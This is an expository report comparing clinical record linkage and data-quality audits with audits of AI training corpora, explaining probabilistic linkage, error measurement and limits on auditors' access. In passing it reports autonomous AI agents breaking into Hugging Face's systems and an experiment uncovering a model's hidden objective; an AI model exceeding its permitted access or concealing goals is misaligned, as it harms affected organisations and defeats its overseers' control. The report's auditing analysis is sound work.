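# Clinical record linkage and data-quality audit as a precedent for auditing AI training corpora

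## Patient datasets, training corpora and what an audit of each must establish

Record linkage means deciding which records, in one file or several, refer to the same person or thing. Hospitals and health agencies have done this for decades because one patient's records are spread across general practices, hospital wards, laboratories, pharmacies and, eventually, a register of deaths. They have developed methods for removing duplicates, measuring how often linkage goes wrong, and controlling who may see the linked records.

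An AI training corpus is all the text, images and other data used to train a model, including data added after the first stage of training. Like a patient dataset, it comes from many sources and contains many duplicates. Outsiders cannot inspect the corpora of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and have to rely on the developers' statements. Clinical methods might help them check those statements, but no published work seems to make the comparison in full. Any answer therefore has to draw on the separate literatures on clinical data and AI training data, and much of it has to be inference.

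*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. Verification is the narrower task of confirming that one specific claim is true. The claims at issue here are provenance claims, which are statements about where data came from, how it was obtained and processed, or what was left out. An example is a developer's assurance that its web crawler obeyed websites' opt-out signals.

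### How a linked patient dataset is made

During the covid-19 pandemic, NHS Digital, the agency that then ran national data for England's health service, joined general-practice records, hospital episodes, death registrations, covid-19 test results and dispensed medicines for 54.4 million people, more than 96% of the population. *Linked electronic health records for research on a nationwide cohort* (Wood, Denholm and colleagues, 2021) describes the linkage. Each patient should have one NHS number. A matching service checks the number on an incoming record against the age, sex and postcode in a national register. If the number is missing or fails the check, the service compares how closely the personal details agree and gives the match a confidence score. NHS Digital then replaces the number with a meaningless key, so that researchers can join a person's records without learning who the person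 is.

The matching service aims for 99% accuracy, but researchers did not receive confidence scores for individual patients. They relied on monthly reports showing that 97 to 100% of submitted records included an NHS number and other key details. These reports are reassuring about the completeness of the input but do not measure matching errors. The benefit of linking is clearer. Of 98,721 first strokes and transient ischaemic attacks between January and October 2020, 30% appeared only in general-practice records and 4% only in the death register, so a study of hospital records alone would have missed about a third of them.

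MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, shows the same work at a smaller scale and in more detail. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team extracted records from the hospital's data warehouse and its intensive-care system, and wrote scripts to convert them to a common format. To learn which patients had died after leaving hospital, they compared names, social security numbers and dates of birth with the Massachusetts death register. Of 590,325 people in the hospital's records, 150,832 had at least one candidate match, and the team accepted a match for 65,805. They wanted high sensitivity, the share of true matches that a method finds. Finally, they gave patients random identifiers, removed names and other identifying details from the notes, and shifted each patient's dates by a fixed offset,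 which hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them.

Anyone who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can access MIMIC-IV. The English records, however, stay inside a secure research environment, a controlled computer system where approved people can analyse sensitive data but not remove it.

### How a training corpus is made

The best documented example is Olmo 3, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI published together with their training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

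The next step was deduplication, which means finding repeated records or documents within one collection and merging or removing them. The first pass removed exact copies and left 12.8 billion documents. The second removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and left 9.8 billion. The last pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, which cut the remaining text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

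The team added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia to the web pages, making a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To decide how much of each source to use, they trained many tiny models on different proportions and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. They then drew 5.9 trillion tokens for training accordingly. The training mixture had 4.5 trillion tokens of web pages, down from 8.1 trillion in the pool, and 409 billion tokens of code, up from 137 billion because the team repeated it. So even with a complete and accurate list of sources, an auditor would not know how much of each the model was trained on.

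The model then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, and after that on long documents. Post-training followed, using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards. An audit confined to the web crawl would miss the data used in these later stages. The stages are small, but Ettinger and colleagues observe that data resembling test tasks tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

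Frontier developers follow the same broad outline but publish far less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a form that European Union law now requires, lists Common Crawl, pages that the company's own crawler gathered from about 2018 to December 2025, non-public material from partners, private datasets from other third parties, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT (subject to their settings and opt-outs), synthetic data from models including GPT-5.4, and work by hired professionals. For the amount of text, OpenAI ticked the top box, "More than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for a mid-sized model. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5 in two sentences, as a proprietary mix of public online information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic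 data, cleaned by methods including deduplication.

### Four questions

An auditor of either kind of collection can ask:

1. Is the collection internally sound?
2. Does it match its sources?
3. Is the description of it true?
4. Did this collection, and no other, produce the model?

Clinical practice is good at checking that a dataset is internally sound. Johnson and colleagues wrote automatic tests for MIMIC-IV, including checks that every diagnosis code exists in the accompanying code table and that at least 99% of intensive-care stays have a heart-rate measurement. Such tests detect broken software and lost files but would miss a competent forgery, because someone inventing a database could also invent the heart rates.

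Comparing records with their source is harder, and clinical researchers do it less often than one might expect. Wassell, Butler-Henderson and Verspoor (2026), in *A Framework for Transparent Reporting of Data Quality Analysis*, distinguish the organisation that generates data from the one that receives it, and find that most checking happens at the point of reuse, after someone has transformed the records. By then the people checking may not know what happened in the clinic. In one of their examples, a policy requires clinicians to record which side of the body an injury is on. The field looks fit for use if judged by the policy, but a breakdown by clinician shows that some never fill it in and others always enter the same side.

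Clinical researchers rarely question whether a dataset's description is true, because they usually know that the hospital exists and that it treated the patients. That assumption can be wrong. In 2020 two leading medical journals retracted papers based on a hospital database from the company Surgisphere that independent reviewers had been unable to examine. There is less reason to assume that descriptions of AI data are true. MIT's *Data Provenance for AI*, an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 68% of the time and had error rates above 50%. Those datasets were published, which suggests that carelessness alone can make descriptions unreliable. Outsiders who have only the description can still grade its completeness. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an assessment of Anthropic's public summary for that model, gives the section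 on public data sources 18% for completeness. Such a grade shows how much a developer has disclosed, but not whether the disclosure is accurate.

The link between corpus and model has no real clinical counterpart. The nearest is the link between a published study and the dataset it names, which a sceptic with access can check by rerunning the analysis; Johnson and colleagues released code that fully reproduces one such study. Rerunning the training of a language model does not settle the matter in the same way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that computers round the result of nearly every operation and that different hardware adds numbers in different orders, so even following a published recipe exactly produces slightly different model weights. That difference could conceal the use of undisclosed data. To address this, the paper presents a small model whose training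 steps anyone can replay, one at a time, and check to the last bit.

Even Olmo 3 falls short of this. Ettinger and colleagues call the training mixes they released "reconstructions" of the data sampled during the training runs. *SwaFlow* (2026) reused the main mix and found passages marked for removal but no instructions for removing them. It kept the passages, so its training corpus differs from the one behind the Olmo models. The marked passages appear in 14.3% of the web documents but make up only 1.63% of the text. If this can happen with a developer that wants to be checked, a published corpus is weak evidence of what a particular model was trained on. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), provenance records can establish which datasets were eligible for training, but it takes a separate proof to establish which batches of data the developer used.

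Most arguments over frontier models concern things that clinical audits assume rather than routinely check. To find out whether a developer trained on pirated books, or on conversations that users had withheld, an auditor must establish whether the developer's description of its data is true and whether the collection it provides is the one it used. Checking that a corpus has no duplicates and matches its sources would not settle either point.

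### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can establish depends on what the developer provides. The fullest access is to the corpus itself, which lets an auditor search for a disputed book, count duplicates, or compare a sample of documents with the websites they supposedly came from.

The next best thing is the developer's records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-stamped log that would reveal any later tampering. It would record the source, collection method and licence of each part of a corpus, the filtering and deduplication rules, the dataset version used in each training run, and who approved any exceptions. But the developer writes the log, so an entry could be false from the start, and the protection against tampering would not detect that.

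Most outsiders have access only to the finished model. They can try to judge from its behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus, which is called membership inference. Much of the current debate about access concerns only access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a spectrum from black-box access, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, where the auditor also sees the model's internal workings. Even white-box access does not include the training data. The paper mentions an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

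Brundage and colleagues sort auditors' access into four assurance levels. At the first level, auditors query the model and accept the company's attestations about training. At the second, they see subsets of the training data and samples of the logs. At the third, they get the training data itself, with cryptographic records of its use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level would be possible by early 2027 at the earliest. They also warn that audits at the first two levels can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

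Companies can place tight limits on outside investigators. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation concerned a security breach, not training data, but there is little reason to expect that auditors of a corpus would get easier terms.

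To determine whether a given collection produced a given model, an auditor needs the corpus, the records, the model and a way to link all three.

### Where the comparison may fail

Two hospital numbers either belong to the same patient or they do not, regardless of what the files record. Somebody could therefore in principle confirm a false match (two records joined although they belong to different people) or a missed match (two records left apart although they belong to the same person). Whether two documents count as duplicates depends on the similarity threshold chosen. Ettinger and colleagues treated two PDFs as duplicates at a similarity of about 75%. A threshold of 90% would have given fewer duplicates, and nobody could say which threshold was correct. Even the size of a corpus depends on how it is measured. The main Olmo 3 mix is 5.93 trillion tokens by its developers' count and 6.35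 trillion in *SwaFlow*, which used a different tokenizer and kept the marked passages.

Hospitals and AI companies also have different motives. Hospitals usually want errors found, and the MIMIC-IV team uses the faults that researchers report to improve the database. Wassell and colleagues note that clinicians may choose among similar diagnosis codes according to which one attracts payment, but the typical clinical error is a mistyped birthday or a changed surname, and the methods suit such errors. AI companies resist access, citing trade secrecy and privacy, and a developer that had used data unlawfully would have another reason to keep auditors away from it. Methods that work well on honest mistakes may work poorly when the audited party chooses what auditors see.

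Patient datasets and training corpora also differ in size, though not in a simple way. MIMIC-IV is tiny by AI standards. *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality*, which used a recent version, reports 364,627 patients. But the English sources together hold about 10.9 billion records (with some overlap among the hospital files), more than the 9.7 billion web documents in the deduplicated Olmo 3 pool. A dispensing record is only a few coded fields, though, whereas a document in that pool averages about 3,800 bytes of free text. The English matching service also compares each record with a register of known people. No such register exists for all the world's documents, so a developer looking for duplicates has to compare the documents with one another.

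## How probabilistic record linkage decides that two records belong to one patient

If every record carried a correct number unique to one patient, linkage would only require looking the number up. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) traces record linkage to Halbert Dunn, who wrote in 1946 that each person creates a "Book of Life" whose pages are records of birth, marriage, illness and death. Record linkage was his name for assembling the pages into a volume. He saw this as a logistical problem that a birth certificate number and a central index would solve. But some countries have no such number for patients. In the United States, Congress barred funding for one in 1998, according to *Universal Patient Identifier and Interoperability for Detection of Serious Drug Interactions*. Even where a number exists, staff mistype it or leave it out, and linkage then has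 to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, any of which may be wrong.

Howard Newcombe and colleagues wrote the first program for probabilistic record linkage in 1959. They wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, but the two sets shared no identifying number. The program compared surnames, initials, birthplaces and other details, then calculated whether the agreements were more likely if the two records belonged to the same couple or to different couples. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

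Ten years later, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned Newcombe's procedure into a mathematical theory. Their model is still one of the most widely used in American health care, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026).

### Cleaning, blocking and comparing

Linkage begins by putting the records into a common form. NHS England's *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm* describes typical steps. The software converts names to capitals, removes invalid characters and, at one stage, replaces variants of a first name with a standard form, so that Jon becomes Johnny. Cleaning can also introduce errors. The software is designed for postcodes with a space in the middle, so a postcode without one may fail to match.

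Comparing every pair of records is usually impractical. Newcombe's two files would produce 3.9 billion pairs. Blocking reduces the number by comparing only records that share some value, such as a birth date. Newcombe blocked on Soundex codes, which reduce a surname to its first letter and three digits, so names that sound alike often get the same code. In one example, the surname is Ayad on the marriage record and Ayot on the birth record. Both become A300, so the program still compares the two records.

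Blocking can miss true matches because the program never compares records that differ on the blocking value. If it blocks on birth date alone, for example, it misses a true match when one record has the wrong birth date. Blocking several times on different fields reduces this risk, since a pair missed in one pass can turn up in another.

The program then compares each pair field by field. The simplest result is "agrees" or "disagrees", but names need a score that allows for partial matches. A common choice is the Jaro–Winkler score, which rates the similarity of two strings from 0 to 1. It handles typing errors well but uses no information about names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) points out that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, although they are probably different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50.

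### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The model uses two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make mistakes. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. It is about 0.5 for sex and tiny for a full date of birth.

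Dividing m by u gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable some evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is that the two records belong to one person. Taking logarithms lets the program add up the evidence from different fields:

- weight for agreement = log2(m / u)
- weight for disagreement = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each extra point doubles the odds in favour of a match.

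In an invented example, two hospitals have 100,000 records each, which makes 10 billion possible pairs. Only 8,000 of these are true matches. One pair has the same surname, birth date and sex but different postcodes.

| Field | Result | m | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.002 | +8.89 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.97 | 0.00004 | +14.57 |
| Sex | agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 |
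| Postcode | disagrees | 0.80 | 0.0002 | −2.32 |
| Total | | | | about +22.1 |

The different postcodes lower the score by only 2.32 points because a fifth of true matches also disagree on postcode. A disagreement on sex, which is rare among true matches, would have lowered it by 5.6.

A weight of 22.1 means that this pattern is about 4.6 million times more probable for two records of one person than for records of two different people. But with 10 billion pairs to compare, about 400 pairs of different people would show the pattern by coincidence, along with about 1,460 of the 8,000 true matches (8,000 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.20). The chance that this pair is a true match is therefore 1,460 in 1,860, or about 79%. If the postcodes had agreed, the weight would have been 36.4. About 5,800 true matches would fit that pattern, against an expected 0.08 false ones, so the chance of a true match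 would exceed 99.99%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

odds of a match after comparison = odds before comparison × likelihood ratio

Before any comparison, the odds that a pair is a match are 1 to 1.25 million. Multiplying by 4.6 million gives about 3.65 to 1, which is the same 79% probability. In these files, a pair needs a weight of about 20.3 to be more likely a match than not, and about 26.9 for a 99% probability. The same arithmetic should apply to an auditor searching a training corpus of billions of documents for one disputed text, though this is an inference, not a published finding. A resemblance that would be convincing between two documents picked in advance may be weak evidence when it is found by searching billions.

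Blocking reduces the number of pairs to compare without changing the result for the pairs it keeps. If the program compares only records with the same birth date, the 10 billion pairs shrink to about 408,000, of which 7,760 are true matches. Birth date no longer counts as evidence, but the starting odds of a match are much higher, so the pair in the example still comes out at 79%. The program misses the other 240 true matches because their birth dates conflict.

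Real systems refine the model in several ways. Fellegi and Sunter already accounted for how common a value is, because two records that agree on "Xander" are more likely to match than two that agree on "John". Barboi and colleagues used a version that leaves a missing field out of the sum instead of counting it as a disagreement.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are conditionally independent. This means that among true matches, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more or less likely, and that the same holds among pairs that do not match. This assumption is often false. Someone who marries may change surname and address together, and twins share a birth date and usually a surname and postcode. If the fields in the example were independent in this way, the expected number of false pairs agreeing on all four would be less than one, but every pair of same-sex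 twins living at home, with one twin in each hospital's file, would agree on all four.

Statisticians have built models that allow for these connections. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison in which such a model was more accurate than the simple model when the available fields were poor at telling people apart, and about equally accurate when the fields were good at it. The simple model therefore seems least reliable when the fields don't distinguish people well.

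### Estimating the probabilities without known matches

Hospitals rarely have a large set of pairs whose true status they know, so they have to estimate m and u from the unlabelled records. In the late 1980s William Winkler and Matthew Jaro independently proposed the expectation-maximisation algorithm for this. The two most widely used free programs, fastLink and Splink, both use it. It works as follows:

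1. Guess m and u for every field, and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use these guesses to calculate each pair's probability of being a match, as in the example.
3. Recalculate m, u and the share of matches, using those probabilities as fractional counts. A pair with a 79% probability counts as 0.79 of a match when estimating m, and as 0.21 of a non-match when estimating u.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

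Probabilistic record linkage can work without labels because true matches tend to agree on several fields at once, while records of different people usually agree on only one or two by coincidence. The algorithm uses this pattern to separate the pairs into two groups, but these don't necessarily correspond to "same person" and "different people". In a file with many families, for example, it may count relatives as matches because they share a surname and postcode.

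### Thresholds and human review

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, keeps separate those below the lower one, and sends those in between to a person. The user sets the thresholds by choosing what share of non-matching pairs the program may link and what share of true matches it may keep separate.

Four fields that either agree or disagree can produce 16 patterns. The program ranks them by weight and accepts patterns from the top until it reaches the limit for false matches. It then rejects patterns from the bottom until it reaches the limit for missed matches. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for human review.

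The proof assumes that m and u are correct, and the user still has to choose sensible error limits. In the example, even an error rate of one in a million non-matching pairs would allow 10,000 false matches, more than the number of true ones.

The pair with a 79% probability is an obvious candidate for review. Linking every pair like it would create about 400 false matches, and rejecting them all would miss about 1,460 true ones. In 1968 Benjamin Tepping suggested choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Without the option of review, linking these pairs makes sense only if a false match does less than about 3.65 times as much harm as a missed match. The best threshold depends on the purpose of the linkage, so a research team counting strokes might accept pairs that a hospital pharmacy should reject.

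Human reviewers also disagree. Barboi and colleagues had two people independently judge each of 62,000 pairs from Indiana health data, using the complete reference data from both records. The reviewers agreed on 96.1% of the pairs, and a third person decided the rest. The team sampled the pairs at random because it wanted to build a gold standard, a set of pairs whose true status is known. Disagreement is probably more common in the doubtful band between the thresholds.

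Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the records whether they describe the same person. Binette and Steorts give an example from a United Nations inquiry into killings in El Salvador's civil war. One report names Julian Andres Ramos Rojas and another names "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same date and place of death. The two reports could describe one man, or a father and son.

### From pairs to persons

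A patient may have dozens of records, and the program's decisions about pairs can contradict one another. It might link record A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The simplest remedy is to group all records connected by a chain of links. However, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that one false link can then join two unrelated groups. Comparing each new record with only one representative of each group avoids this, but tends to leave too many records apart.

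If each file has only one record per person, the program can rule out many errors by allowing each record at most one match. Jaro did this when he matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, with a follow-up survey. He chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total weight, then applied the thresholds.

### Fixed rules and England's Master Person Service

Many systems use deterministic linkage, which relies on fixed rules instead of probabilities. An example is "link if the patient number and birth date agree". The rules are often applied in order from strict to lenient. Binette and Steorts say such rules are the most common method in practice and are appealing because they are simple and fast.

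England's Master Person Service is a large example. It tries to find each incoming record in the national register of patients, and stops at the first success:

1. **Cross-check.** The NHS number and birth date must agree exactly with the register. If they do not, a second check accepts a birth date with one wrong part (day, month or year) or certain swapped digits, as long as the name or the first half of the postcode also agrees. For names, the first letter of the given name and the first three of the surname are enough.
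2. **Alphanumeric trace.** The record must include a surname, year of birth and sex. All of these must agree with the register, as must any other details supplied, although names need only sound alike and old addresses count. The service accepts a match only if exactly one person fits. A different general practice is enough to rule someone out.
3. **Algorithmic trace.** The service collects up to 50 candidates by blocking on four combinations of fields, such as birth date, postcode and sex. It scores each field from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. The highest score wins, unless another candidate is within five points, in which case the service returns no match.

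If all three fail, the service searches a store of earlier records that it could not find in the register. It may then create a new identifier, or a single-use one if it has too little information.

The third step averages its scores, so sex counts as much as birth date. With Fellegi–Sunter weights, birth date was worth 14.57 points in the worked example and sex 0.99. In one of NHS England's examples, the records of Jon Smith-Jones and James Smith have the same birth date, sex and postcode, and score 88 out of 100. The five-point rule can help prevent a wrong match, but only if the right person is also among the candidates.

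Most records never reach that stage. NHS England's *Case studies* gives provisional counts for about 21 million hospital admission records from 2021–22. The exact check on NHS number and birth date matched 98.3% of them. The more lenient check matched another 72,512 and the algorithmic trace 19,516. The service could not find the remaining 259,000 or so (1.2%) in the register, usually because the birth date was invalid. Hospital records reach the service without names, so the second step never runs, and the third accepts only a single person with exactly the same birth date, postcode and sex. These figures do not show how many of the matches were correct.

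Fixed rules can fail badly when records contain placeholder values. In another case, based on real results, three records have different NHS numbers and hospital numbers, so they almost certainly belong to three people. But all three have a default birth date of 1 January 1880 and a dummy postcode, and the service gave them the same identifier. A Fellegi–Sunter model that accounted for how common each value is would treat agreement on a default date as weak evidence.

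Analysts used to get these identifiers with little or no explanation. NHS England now produces a dataset, available on request, that explains in plain terms how the service arrived at each one. A similar record could help an auditor of a training corpus find out which rule removed a given document and what that document supposedly duplicated, though this is an inference from the NHS example. Producing the record would take a developer little work if the deduplication software saved the information as it ran.

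Studies of health data have mostly found probabilistic linkage more accurate than fixed rules, according to Binette and Steorts. The results were less clear when Almadani, Albogami and Alrwisan (2026), in *Linking Electronic Health Records for Multiple Sclerosis Research*, linked anonymised records of Saudi patients to the hospital records they came from. They first tested each method by linking a dataset to a copy of itself. This favoured fixed rules, because a copy has no typing errors or changed addresses to prevent exact matches. On F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (the share of reported matches that are true), fixed rules averaged 97.2% and the probabilistic method 93.9%.

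On the real data, fixed rules matched 46.6% to 86.6% of the 2,247 patients, depending on the fields used, and the probabilistic method matched 65.5% to 95.4%. Almadani and colleagues had no gold standard for these data, so some of the extra matches may be false.

Fixed rules and probabilistic linkage can also work together. *Building the National Database of Health Centred on the Individual* describes how a Brazilian team used fixed rules to reduce 1.09 billion health records to 403 million, then applied probabilistic linkage, re-estimating m and u on a random sample of a million. NHS England's *Data Linkage Hub* reports that it is also working on a probabilistic model, using Splink.

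### The hospital patient index and its two faults

A hospital keeps the results of linkage in a master patient index, a list that gives each patient one identifier and stores the details staff use to recognise them. Some indexes keep conflicting details instead of overwriting them. *Assessment of scalability and performance of the record linkage tool E-PIX®* describes a German system that stores every version of a patient's name and other details, links them to one identifier, and marks one version as the primary identity. This makes it easier to see why the system joined two records, and presumably to separate them if the match was wrong.

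An index may hold two records for one patient (a missed match) or one record for two patients (a false match). Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019) describes missed matches as much more common but false matches as more dangerous, with consequences that include the unnecessary removal of a kidney. Missed matches can do harm too. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* explains that staff may create a temporary second record when a patient arrives as an emergency or has changed address. Until someone merges the two records, doctors may have trouble finding test results filed under the temporary one.

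Many quoted duplicate rates are second-hand, but Mutemaringa, Heekes and colleagues measured the rate in the index they work with, which covers patients in South Africa's Western Cape province (*Record linkage for Routinely Collected Health Data*, 2022). They link records in a series of fixed-rule passes. Duplicates fell from about 16.8% of the index in December 2015 to 9.6% in October 2020. *Federating patients identities* estimates a similar rate, about 9%, for a French database of 359,339 files on rare diseases.

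So even well-maintained indexes may have about one duplicate for every ten records. The true rates could be higher, since counts include only the duplicates that someone has found. Records that mistakenly combine two patients are even harder to count, because each looks like an ordinary record for one person.

### What language models add

Fellegi–Sunter programs compare spelling, but language models can also use what they have learned about names, places and organisations. Dasanaike's EnsembleLink uses language models in two stages. For each record, one language model and a simpler comparison of short letter sequences each pick the 30 most similar records from the other file. Further models and spelling scores then rank these candidates. The program gives more weight to the scorers that most often agree with the consensus, so it needs no labelled pairs. It can search a million records without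 blocking.

Dasanaike compared it with fastLink and Splink on several tasks. The F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, include these:

| Task | EnsembleLink | fastLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voters who had changed address | 97.5 | 96.7 | 97.4 |
| Companies, products and other records, with added errors | 83.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| Names in six languages to their English forms | 75.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
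| Summaries of US bills to the bills' texts | 94.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wikipedia articles in six languages to the English articles | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of the tasks uses patient records. The voter files are the closest, and the new method has almost no advantage on them. In a separate simulation, the older programs also handled misspellings, nicknames and missing values well. They failed when first names and surnames were swapped or when names were in different scripts, both of which can happen in hospital records. The new method's large gains are on longer texts, which patient-matching software was never designed for. Language models may therefore be more useful to auditors of training corpora than to hospitals.

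An auditor would also need to know how often a program reports a match that does not exist. Dasanaike tested this by removing the correct record for a fifth of the queries. EnsembleLink still linked 6.5% of the voters who had no match, compared with 1.8% for fastLink and 8.8% for Splink. EnsembleLink also linked about 34% of the names in other languages that had no match.

A rival program, fuzzylink, uses a commercial language model (GPT-5.2 in these tests) to judge some of the pairs. When it could do this on the test data itself, it scored higher than EnsembleLink on several tasks, including the records with added errors (87.8). But this requires sending records to an outside company, which many hospitals' data agreements presumably forbid.

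Language models can also judge directly whether a new record belongs to a group of records already linked, but Han and colleagues found a serious fault in this approach. They tested models on French public contracts, using official company numbers hidden from the models as the correct answers. For each of 266 companies, they showed each model between one and 16 correct records and asked whether a new record belonged to the same company. They kept the new record the same and changed only the size of the group.

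With 16 records instead of one, six open-weight models wrongly accepted similarly named companies more often, with increases of 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points. The rate rose from 0.5% to 24.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to 22% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The models also accepted many more correct records, but mostly because they answered yes more readily; their ability to distinguish correct records from incorrect ones improved only slightly. Prompt length was not the cause, because repeating one record 16 times lowered the false-match rate in five of the six open models.

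One mistake also made the next more likely. When Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records with a record from another company, the model Qwen2.5-32B accepted a further record from that company 55.1% of the time, up from 30.8%. In a patient index, the same effect would mean that one wrongly linked record makes further records from the same wrong patient more likely to be linked. Earlier mistakes do not change a Fellegi–Sunter score, because it depends only on the two records compared, but an error can still spread through chains of links.

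The effect of group size disappeared on Czech and Bulgarian contracts, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. The effect of a wrong record remained on these contracts, and for Qwen2.5-32B it was larger, with acceptance rising from 2.4% to 67.5%. Patient records with a full name, birth date and address may be more like these contracts, but nobody seems to have tested that.

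Using labelled examples to set a stricter threshold for admitting a record to a group helped, but rechecking the groups afterwards did not. For five of the six open models, the stricter threshold found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches as comparing each new record with only the first record in the group, with no detectable increase in the share of false matches.

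## How linkage errors are measured

NHS England's counts for hospital admissions show how many records the Master Person Service matched, but not how many of those matches were right. Many organisations publish only this kind of figure. WA Health's *Measures of linkage quality*, from Western Australia's government linkage service, notes that completeness (the share of records linked to at least one other) is relatively easy to measure. Measuring errors is harder because it requires knowing which records truly belong together, and linkage is needed because this isn't known for every record.

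### Match rates and accuracy

A match rate counts false matches as successes. Lendle, Kollhorst and Intemann (2025), in *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage*, joined German insurance claims to two cancer registries using details such as birth year, sex, area of residence and date of diagnosis. They knew the right answers, roughly 200 true matches, from a separate linkage based on coded personal identifiers. Some of the methods they compared did as follows:

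| Method | Links made | True links | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, unique pairs only | 95 | 56 | 59% | 28% |
| Fixed rules written by experts | 289 | 155 | 54% | 76% |
| Neural network | 286 | 94 | 33% | 46% |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 213 | 164 | 77% | 81% |

The fixed rules and the neural network made almost the same number of links, but the neural network's links were correct far less often. The best method made fewer links than either. None of the methods did very well, largely because a third of the 42,817 registry patients shared their birth year, sex, area and quarter of diagnosis with at least one other patient.

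A match rate also depends on how many people are in both files, which researchers often don't know. If only 70% of a cohort has ever been to hospital, a 70% match rate with hospital records could mean that the linkage made no errors. If everyone in the cohort has been to hospital, the same rate means that the linkage missed at least 30% of them.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value avoid these problems. Specificity, the share of non-matching pairs that a method correctly keeps apart, is much less useful because almost all pairs are non-matches. A program with 10,000 false matches in the earlier example would still have a specificity of 99.9999%. In *Quality assessment in data linkage* (2021), Doidge, Christen and Harron also advise against comparing methods by F1, the score used in Dasanaike's tests, because it depends on how many links each method makes. In their view, every way of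 measuring linkage quality either finds only some of the errors or only estimates them.

### Gold standards from unique identifiers

The most direct way to measure linkage errors is to take records that have a reliable unique identifier, link them without it, and then use it to check the links. Shumba, Bor and colleagues (2025), in *Record linkage without patient identifiers*, did this with HIV test results from Ekurhuleni, a mostly urban district in South Africa. They wanted to link 2,017,290 results in the clinics' database to 2,414,059 in the national laboratory's, without names or patient numbers. The identifier was the barcode that the laboratory gives each blood specimen, which was in nearly all the laboratory's records but only 34% of the clinics'.

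The barcodes identified 608,210 true matches. Exact matching on year and month of birth, sex, clinic, test type, test date and result found 419,658 of them, a sensitivity of 69.0%. It made 441,300 links, so its positive predictive value was 95.1%. Allowing the test dates to differ by up to five days raised sensitivity to 75.7% and lowered positive predictive value only slightly, to 94.5%. However, the 45,777 links added by the looser rule were less accurate than the rest, with 40,630 of them, or about 89%, being true matches.

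Shumba and colleagues also tested the gold standard. Only 0.03% of the barcode matches disagreed on all six other details they checked. By comparing this with 100,000 random pairs, they estimated that about 0.06% of the barcode matches were false.

They then linked records by barcode where possible, then by exact matching, and finally by the looser rule. This linked 71.9% of the clinics' results, with an estimated sensitivity of 85.9% and positive predictive value of 96.8%. These estimates assume that barcodes were missing completely at random, which the team could not test. If staff who recorded barcodes also copied dates and results more carefully, the method would do worse on the two-thirds of records without barcodes.

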